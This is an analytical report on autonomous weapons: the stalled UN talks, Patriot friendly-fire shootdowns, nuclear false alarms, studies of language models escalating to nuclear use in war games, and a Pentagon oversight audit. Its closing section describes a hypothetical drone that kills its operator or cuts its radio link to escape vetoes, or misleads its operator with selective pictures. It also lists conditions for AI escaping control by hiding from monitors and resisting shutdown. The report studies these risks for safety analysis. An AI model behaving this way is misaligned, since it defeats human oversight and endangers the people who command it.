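Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN convention that bans blinding lasers. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing rules, but did not decide whether the rules will be binding. An agreement is still possible, but the states with the most to give up can veto one under the CCW. They will probably either accept rules that require little of them or stay out of a stronger treaty that other states write.

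### Why one state can block the rest

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a short general treaty with separate protocols, most of which deal with one kind of weapon. Binding limits on autonomous weapons under it would need a new protocol. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

A single state can also delay the proceedings. When the CCW's review conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. It wanted the European Union and other observers to speak only in one session at the end of the week, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*. The president suspended the opening session soon after it began, and further objections led to some formal meetings being cancelled. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's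 disarmament chief, regretted that such disputes had also kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let the others write one and stay out. That it still resists one suggests that it expects a new rule to cause trouble even for non-members, perhaps by making their allies and customers uneasy.

RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites a Guardian report that the CCW had made no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. That is nearly right, although in 2003 the parties added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, which does not ban any weapon.

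### Thirteen years of talks

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts and set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. In 2021 a review conference told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots thought fell far short of what was needed. Under its next mandate, from 2023, the group had the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a declaration, so states could work on its contents while disagreeing about its legal force.

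The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a draft over 30 days of formal meetings, and the group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch later summarised the text at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that the laws of war apply to it, and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the weapon's users obey those laws. It also lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

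The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That wording does not require AI, so it could cover old weapons such as Harpy as well as new ones. Agreement on the description was an achievement in itself, because for years states had been able to avoid the subject by disputing what counted as an autonomous weapon.

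### What the diplomats cut

American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The UN had switched off its cameras and asked campaigners to leave. Each delegation had about ten lawyers, nearly double the number many other countries sent. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists many of the same cuts, and several governments publicly complained about them the following week.

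| Subject | Earlier drafts or proposals | Text of 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the weapon | Predictable and reliable | People can understand its use and expected effects |
| Choice of target | A person reviews military targets that AI has identified | "Control and human judgment" |
| Changes during a mission | A person authorises major changes to the mission or targets | Left for later talks |
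| Working out what happened | Traceable and explainable | General measures on accountability |
| Ethics | States take it into account | No reference |

The second row matters most because a weapon would no longer be autonomous if a person had to review every target before an attack. The deleted clause may have been narrower, since Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* says it covered only certain targets.

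The phrase that stayed in the text is much more open to interpretation. According to the UN transcript of the expert group's debate, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Italy noted that people can exercise it "directly or indirectly". A crew that only sets a drone's search area and target types might claim to have exercised indirect control, and another country's government could cite the same text to reject that claim.

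The cuts did not make any weapon legal, because the text is not binding and, as Panama pointed out, nobody may read it as weakening existing law. In Brazil's view, that law already bans weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. But the cuts make the next round of talks harder, because states that want "predictable" back will need the consent of those that took it out. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross still thought the text was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty, and Germany called it an "excellent result" given how far apart the governments were.

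### Ban some, restrict the rest

Most supporters of new rules want a two-tier system that would ban some autonomous weapons and allow others under conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposes banning weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people directly. For the rest, Al Bayan reports, the ICRC would limit the kinds of target and the area and duration of use, and would require a way to switch the weapons off.

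The ICRC bases its case for the second ban on how quickly a person's status can change. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands becomes protected within seconds, and recognising this requires understanding the gesture in context. A tank cannot surrender in the same way, though its crew can, so the proposal protects people in the open better than people inside vehicles.

Phalanx and Harpy would fall into the second tier. A drone that searches a trench for soldiers would be banned. Maven, Lavender and drones with terminal guidance would fall outside both tiers because a person selects or approves the target. The proposal would therefore leave most of the AI that armed forces used in Gaza and Iran unrestricted.

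Some conditions in the second tier work better than others. Jamming can disable a switch that depends on a radio signal but not a timer inside the drone, so a limit on how long the drone may search is a better safeguard than an operator's right to call it back.

The September text keeps the two-tier structure, as France and Spain said, but the first tier adds almost nothing new because the text mainly restricts systems that cannot comply with existing law. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that both of its proposed bans had broad support, but neither is in the text.

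### Who wants binding rules

Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70 by August 2026, and in September Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. By November, around 100 countries backed having legally binding rules within a short time, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. These figures are not all comparable, since a state can be ready to negotiate without insisting on a treaty.

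Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority. Its disarmament committee passed its first resolution on the subject in 2023, according to Atlas of Wars. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the Assembly's resolution of December 2024. A year later, the Assembly asked CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 states supported a committee resolution calling for an instrument to be negotiated. But these resolutions are not binding, so a government gives up very little by voting for one.

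UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called in 2023 for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and they repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that the risks had "intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The ICRC's main concern in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is that users will probably not know who or what their weapon will strike. Austria fears that without common rules, each government will interpret the law in its own way and so weaken it.

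Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that the laws of war already apply in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that war does, and that each state should decide how to keep control of its own.

The United States opposes a binding treaty but wants talks to continue. In 2021 it preferred a non-binding text clarifying what the law requires, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In September 2026 it asked for several years of detailed work on how existing rules apply to these weapons, and for voluntary exchanges about each state's practices. Israel stressed that the agreed elements do not settle what legal form any agreement would take. Al Bayan reports that all three governments consider existing law sufficient.

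Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it does not specify how much testing a commander needs to see before trusting a program to tell a soldier from a farmer. The United States partly concedes this gap by asking for years of clarification, though it can still consistently argue that the law needs explanation rather than new rules.

China said in September that it supports the "continuous development of rules" under the CCW and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. This position is more open than Russia's, but it does not commit China to a treaty. In a 2022 working paper, China described the weapons it considers unacceptable as lethal, free of any human control, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn on their own beyond what people expect. A ban that covered only weapons with all five features would restrict China very little, because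 no sensible general would order such a weapon.

India wanted the group to keep deliberating. It argued that states face different security conditions, and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. Ukraine's position is harder to establish. According to RBC-Ukraine, the Guardian listed Ukraine, China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Ukraine has more reason than most states to want these weapons, so its support would matter. But Ukraine risks little by supporting a protocol that Russia is going to reject.

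The same report put France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. That description fits France poorly. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, France had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, and in November it was seeking support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

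### What the conference decided

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol with both tiers. They wanted it within a year, whereas the United States suggested five. The compromise gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write a text. The group can then recommend a legal form for the text, which could be a binding protocol.

The conference president told reporters that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate instead asks states to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The 2021 mandate also used "elaborate", but applied it to "possible measures", so the parties have moved forward a little. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous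 weapons end with minimal consensus*, but the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. In Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, described the basic problem: "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority".

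Writing the text first and deciding its legal force later could help, because governments may accept stronger language if it might never bind them. The September text is evidence against this, because the United States and Russia fought over single words in it even though it was explicitly non-binding. They presumably expected it to become the basis of something stronger.

### Rules that states set for themselves

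The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review most new ones before development begins and again before forces field them. The officials check for evidence that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and stays within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop or ask its operator before continuing. Weapons whose operator picks the targets are exempt from review, as are human-supervised defences such as Phalanx. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

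In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days. 谭 (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, that the new version had not appeared by late September. Several clauses of the 2023 directive resemble those that disappeared from the UN text. The United States may want to follow such rules as its own policy without being internationally obliged to, or it may have been avoiding an international promise that its next directive would break.

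The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and has no inspectors, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

Pledges about nuclear weapons are narrower. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach a leader. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi usefully includes a rival, but it covers only the decision itself.

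### A treaty without the main producers

If the CCW fails again in 2028, willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* notes that they did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. They could also use the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

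Some states that want binding rules also want to stay in the CCW. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. Singapore thinks a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of making these weapons stayed out. That is a serious objection, but it assumes the alternative is a treaty that includes those states, which thirteen years of talks have not produced.

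A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would still bind its members. Their armies could not buy the banned weapons, and their companies could not make them for others. The treaty would do much less to cut off the supply of parts, which are ordinary commercial products. It might also influence states that don't join. The United States never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines but hardly used them for decades, though it did later give some to Ukraine.

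The seven states behind the November proposal have little to give up, as none is a leading maker of autonomous weapons or at war with a powerful neighbour. The treaty would therefore most likely help by keeping such weapons out of many armies that do not yet have them. But a member bordering Russia might one day leave, as Finland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

Such a treaty would do little about the rivalry between the largest powers, because it would give none of them a new reason to trust the others. To ease that rivalry, they would need at least an informal understanding among themselves. The United States told the November conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week, RBC-Ukraine reports. An agreement between the United States and China not to field drones that hunt people would not bind Russia, but it would remove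 one of the main reasons each of the two gives for building them.

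## How can autonomous weapons endanger the forces that use them?

Autonomous weapons can hurt their owners, which may also give states a selfish reason to limit them. The weapons can kill friendly troops, and software that misreads a crisis can push a government towards a war it does not want. Loose software rules, missing codes and a crew that trusts its screen are enough to cause this harm, even without misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people intend. In the simple game with invented numbers, two states held back more readily when accidents harmed them more, so the causes and likelihood of these accidents matter.

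### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented cases involve the American Patriot air-defence system. Its software sorts the objects on its radar by type and shows them as icons on a screen. According to MIT Technology Review, the system also exchanges coded signals, called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), with friendly planes.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down a British jet that was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 am on 23 March 2003. As the pilot began his descent, the battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to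 decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

Several safeguards had failed at once. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault the aircrew did not know about, probably a loss of power. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry thought this might also have made it harder for the battery to receive the unencrypted code. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

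On 2 April, two Patriot missiles shot down an F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying back to his aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). He died instantly. This time the software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report on how well the system suited its operators.

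The Patriot did much better at its main job, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, so two, or 18 percent, were attacks on friendly forces. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable rate, but the Army considered the 18 percent unacceptable.

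### Few enemies among many friends

Those nine missiles flew in the same month as some 41,000 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy target. When enemy targets are this rare, even very accurate software will attack many friendly aircraft.

Suppose software correctly identifies 95 percent of enemy missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (both figures are invented). There are 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so on average the software will misidentify 0.4 friendly flights for every 0.95 missiles it correctly identifies. If the battery fires every time the software identifies a missile, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95), or about 30 percent, of its engagements will be against friendly flights.

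| Friendly flights per enemy target | Friends attacked per enemy target | Enemies attacked per enemy target | Share of attacks that hit friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.95 | 0.04% |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 30% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0.95 | 81% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. Finding every enemy missile would only reduce the 30 percent to 29, while making false alarms ten times rarer would reduce it to 4 percent. A manufacturer who advertises only that a weapon finds 95 percent of targets leaves out the false alarm rate, which matters most to friendly troops.

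The real Patriots attacked about one friendly flight in 20,000, half the rate of the hypothetical software. They had many more chances to go wrong than the number of flights suggests, because one aircraft could pass several of the 60 batteries. The Defense Science Board thought there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft.

How often a drone that hunts for trucks attacks its own side depends on where it searches as well as how accurate it is. Behind enemy lines, nearly every military truck is hostile, so the drone's occasional mistakes will rarely hit a friendly one. If the front moves and the same drone searches a road full of its own army's trucks, it will attack many more of them, even though it is no less accurate. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search, which diplomats discuss mainly as protection for civilians, would also protect the troops who launch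 it.

### Why the crews trusted the software

According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so a person was in the loop. But the crew accepted the software's classification. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Automation bias can remove most of the benefit of human approval. In the example with 4,000 friendly flights, suppose an operator approves every attack on a real enemy and catches nine out of ten false alarms. The share of attacks that hit friends then falls from 30 percent to 4 percent. If she trusts the software so much that she catches only one in ten, the share is still 27 percent.

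Hawley traces the crews' trust in the system back many years. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully correct the problem or teach operators about it. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". They practised fixed drills more than judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

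Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had taught them. The British inquiry supports him, as it found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had followed their rules. Over 25 years, the operators' job had gradually changed from controlling the weapon to supervising software that controlled it, but their training had not changed to match.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but it acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require the largely automatic operation that had worked so badly in Iraq. An army can let crews switch between the two, but crews that spend most of their time in automatic mode may get little practice at judging doubtful cases.

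### Faults, unfamiliar conditions and enemy tricks

In October 2007, during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha, a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun fired out of control and killed nine soldiers. Journalists initially suspected the software, and people still cite the accident as a case of a robot killing its own side. The military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a small broken pin. If the inquiry was right, the accident shows that a powerful motor-driven gun can endanger the soldiers near it, but has little to do with computers choosing targets.

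Software can also endanger troops by failing to fire. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have stopped it had been running for more than 100 hours, and a rounding error in its timekeeping had grown until the software searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The designers had expected batteries in Europe to move every few hours, which would have kept the error small, and corrected software did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

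A programmer could find that error in the code and fix it, but a neural network may fail in conditions that its training examples did not cover, with no faulty line of code to fix. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which engineers trained a detector on US Marines walking. The Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Some somersaulted towards it and others moved under a cardboard box, which a human sentry would have noticed, but the detector missed them all.

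An enemy will look for weaknesses in autonomous weapons. It could put decoys in a field to use up an army's drones, or make its own trucks look like the army's. Capturing a single working drone would let the enemy's engineers test one disguise after another. Hacking is harder to notice, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. They also cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced AI models with cleverly written inputs.

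Weaknesses in autonomous weapons are more dangerous when thousands of them run the same software. If a tired gunner mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one, the error is limited to that gunner, but if a software update causes the same error in a fleet of drones, all of them may make it at about the same time.

### Nuclear false alarms

Nuclear warning is the extreme case of the base-rate problem. No state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so every warning of one has been false.

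On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and within minutes concluded that the warning was false. In June 1980 a faulty chip worth less than a dollar produced more false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines. The missile counts on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the satellites and radars again showed no missiles.

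On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellite system had apparently misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

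Petrov's role in preventing a nuclear war is easy to overstate, because he could not have launched anything, his superiors might also have doubted the warning, and much of the story rests on his own account. But he and the NORAD officers had several minutes, a separate source to compare the warning with, and reasons to doubt it. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had one minute, poor communications and years of training in trusting the system. A government's promise to keep a person in control of nuclear weapons adds little safety if that person has no time to doubt a warning and no other information to check it against.

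### Fights that start at machine speed

Two automatic systems can also produce a result that neither user wants, even when both work as designed. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price slightly below the competitor's, and the other set its price about 27 percent above, so both prices kept rising. The programs changed prices only about once a day, but nobody stepped in until one copy cost more than $23 million.

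Suppose two navies send uncrewed boats into the same strait. One programs its boats to aim their weapons radar at anything that comes within two kilometres, and the other programs its boats to fire on anything that aims a weapons radar at them. Both rules seem defensive, and each navy may have tested its own thoroughly. But if a current carries two opposing boats within that range, one will aim its radar and the other will fire. If the rest of both fleets have orders to return fire, dozens of boats may be fighting before an officer on either side has read the first report.

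No autonomous weapons are confirmed to have started a battle in this way, so the evidence for this danger comes from reasoning and from markets. A navy could reduce the danger by programming its boats to retreat, or to wait for permission before returning fire, but it would then lose some boats to real attacks. Losing an empty boat is much easier to accept than losing a crew, so navies could in principle have uncrewed weapons hold fire longer than crewed ones. Whether they do depends on how much they fear losing the first exchange.

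### What language models do in crisis games

Armed forces already use language models for planning and analysis, so a model's advice could reach a leader during a crisis. In 2024 two groups of researchers tested how models behave in such situations. Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries that could trade, negotiate, invade or use nuclear weapons. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and most had a few runs that ended in extreme violence or nuclear attacks. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

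*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) says that the models in Lamparth's study were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. The study's own wording, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), is more cautious. It says that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changing the scenario significantly affected them.

Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a longer game with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and privately chose its actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent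 one and notified only the side that had made the choice.

The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. The opponent backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

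GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who tried only games without a deadline would have thought it cautious. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme.

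The 95 percent figure depends partly on how Payne designed the game. Some scenarios told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Accidents happened in 86 percent of games, so they may also account for some of the tactical nuclear attacks. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and admits he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the scenarios. He compared the models with history rather than with people playing the same game, who might also use weapons they would never use in reality. Touchent objects that all the games were in English, and found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese.

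*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with many more answers. Eight models chose a course of action in 151 situations written by experts and involving real countries, giving about 380,000 responses in total. In the 76 situations about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but only in 1.9 percent of its answers, and it also most often chose not to escalate at all.

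The two studies disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. The rest of the difference could come from Payne's instructions, from his simulated accidents, or from the way each threat in a long game provokes another. A model that looks safe when it answers one question at a time could therefore be dangerous over a long crisis.

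The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. Some variation was expected because they used a setting that adds some randomness and shuffled the order of the options. But an officer who asks only once can't tell whether a second attempt would have produced different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be a fair reading of North Korean strategy, but the study was not designed to assess this.

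The wording of a model's instructions matters in other kinds of crisis too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion and much less when they emphasised norms. However, the study counts hostile statements and economic pressure as escalation, so its results are weak evidence about the use of force.

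These experiments are evidence that a language model's advice can depend on a deadline, the language used or a sentence of background that the person asking never thought about, but they do not show that language models are warlike.

### Mistakes that automation can prevent

Human error also leads forces to attack their own side. The Defense Science Board reports that in the same campaign as the Patriot shootdowns, an American aircraft crew fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy one. In 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq visually misidentified two US Army helicopters as Iraqi and shot them down, killing 26 people. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Software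 should therefore be compared with real crews, who get tired and frightened and sometimes make mistakes.

Automation has prevented some fatal mistakes. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with software that automatically pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out. The software has saved more than ten pilots. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is also automatic, and the British inquiry concluded that a working IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented the attack.

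These successes don't show that autonomous weapons would reduce fratricide, because the F-16 software prevents crashes and IFF prevents attacks, whereas an autonomous weapon starts attacks. An army could use the software as a check by requiring both it and a person to identify a target as hostile before a weapon fires. This would protect friendly forces when only one of the two makes a mistake, but it would also block some attacks on real enemies. There appears to be no public data comparing how often autonomous weapons and human crews hit their own side in similar conditions, so it is too early to say which is safer overall.

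### What auditors found at the Pentagon

The Patriot's faults did so much harm partly because test results never reached the crews. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has examined whether the Pentagon is better organised to catch such problems in AI. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers ten projects, including some for automatic target recognition. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

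GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one project each. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The six teams that had identified risks may also be more careful than the four that had not.

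The findings about the oversight office are clearer because they don't depend on a small survey. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the staff who organised it had other work. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon said more cooperation could have helped solve problems they ran into during that time.

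Pete Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. GAO says the term now includes using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use, which the Pentagon demanded in its dispute with Anthropic. This addition is unrelated to whether a model can recognise a friendly aircraft.

GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported. Its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being reorganised.

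## Could more capable military AI act against its own commanders?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that attacked its operator. In his story, the drone got points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to attack. "It killed the operator", Hamilton said, according to DroneXL (2023). He said engineers then deducted points for this, so the drone destroyed the tower that carried the operator's radio signals.

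No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Air Force denied running one and that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, published a correction on 2 June. Hamilton then called the story a thought experiment from outside the military, but he still defended its logic. TWZ quotes him as saying that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". The story is not evidence about real drones, but a small example can show when its logic works.

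### When a veto costs points

Suppose engineers train a simulated drone by reinforcement learning, the same way they train AI pilots. The drone finds ten missile sites and gets 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator would veto strikes on three of the sites. The table shows the drone's total score under three invented sets of rules.

| What the drone does | Points for sites only | 50-point penalty for killing the operator | Same penalty, and no attack without approval |
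|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every veto | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Destroys the radio tower first | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under the first set of rules, the drone scores 30 points less if it obeys. The penalty for killing the operator makes that a bad choice, but the drone can still get round the veto by attacking the tower. Under the last set of rules, a drone that cuts its own link can't attack anything, so obeying earns the most points.

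In the Society's original account, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, a person gave "the final go/no go". If the drone had needed a "go" for each attack, killing that person would have gained it nothing. Hamilton's story therefore makes sense only if the drone was allowed to attack without receiving a signal.

Requiring approval doesn't solve the whole problem. The drone could still earn 100 points if the operator approved the three sites she would otherwise have refused. If a simulated operator approved more attacks when the drone's pictures left out a nearby clinic, training would reward the drone for sending such pictures.

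Trial and error also limits what a simple program can learn. The drone would learn to attack its operator only if the simulator included an operator it could attack, and it happened to try this and gained points for it. Engineers watching the simulation could then see the problem before anyone built the drone. They would have less warning with a system that could use general knowledge of the world to predict the result of an action it had never tried.

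### Three conditions for losing control

A drone that ignores one veto is dangerous, but an army can shoot it down or wait for its battery to run out. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three conditions for this.

To act against its commanders, a military AI would have to make and carry out long plans, hide what it was doing from the people monitoring it, and keep going when they tried to stop it. It would need to combine all of these abilities outside a laboratory.

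The AI must also tend to use those abilities against people's wishes. Somebody could build or instruct it to do so, but researchers worry more about misalignment. The drone's points are an example, because they reward destroying any site, while the Air Force wants only some destroyed. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old place. Similarly, a military program whose training exercises always put the enemy in the east might learn to treat any unit in the east as hostile.

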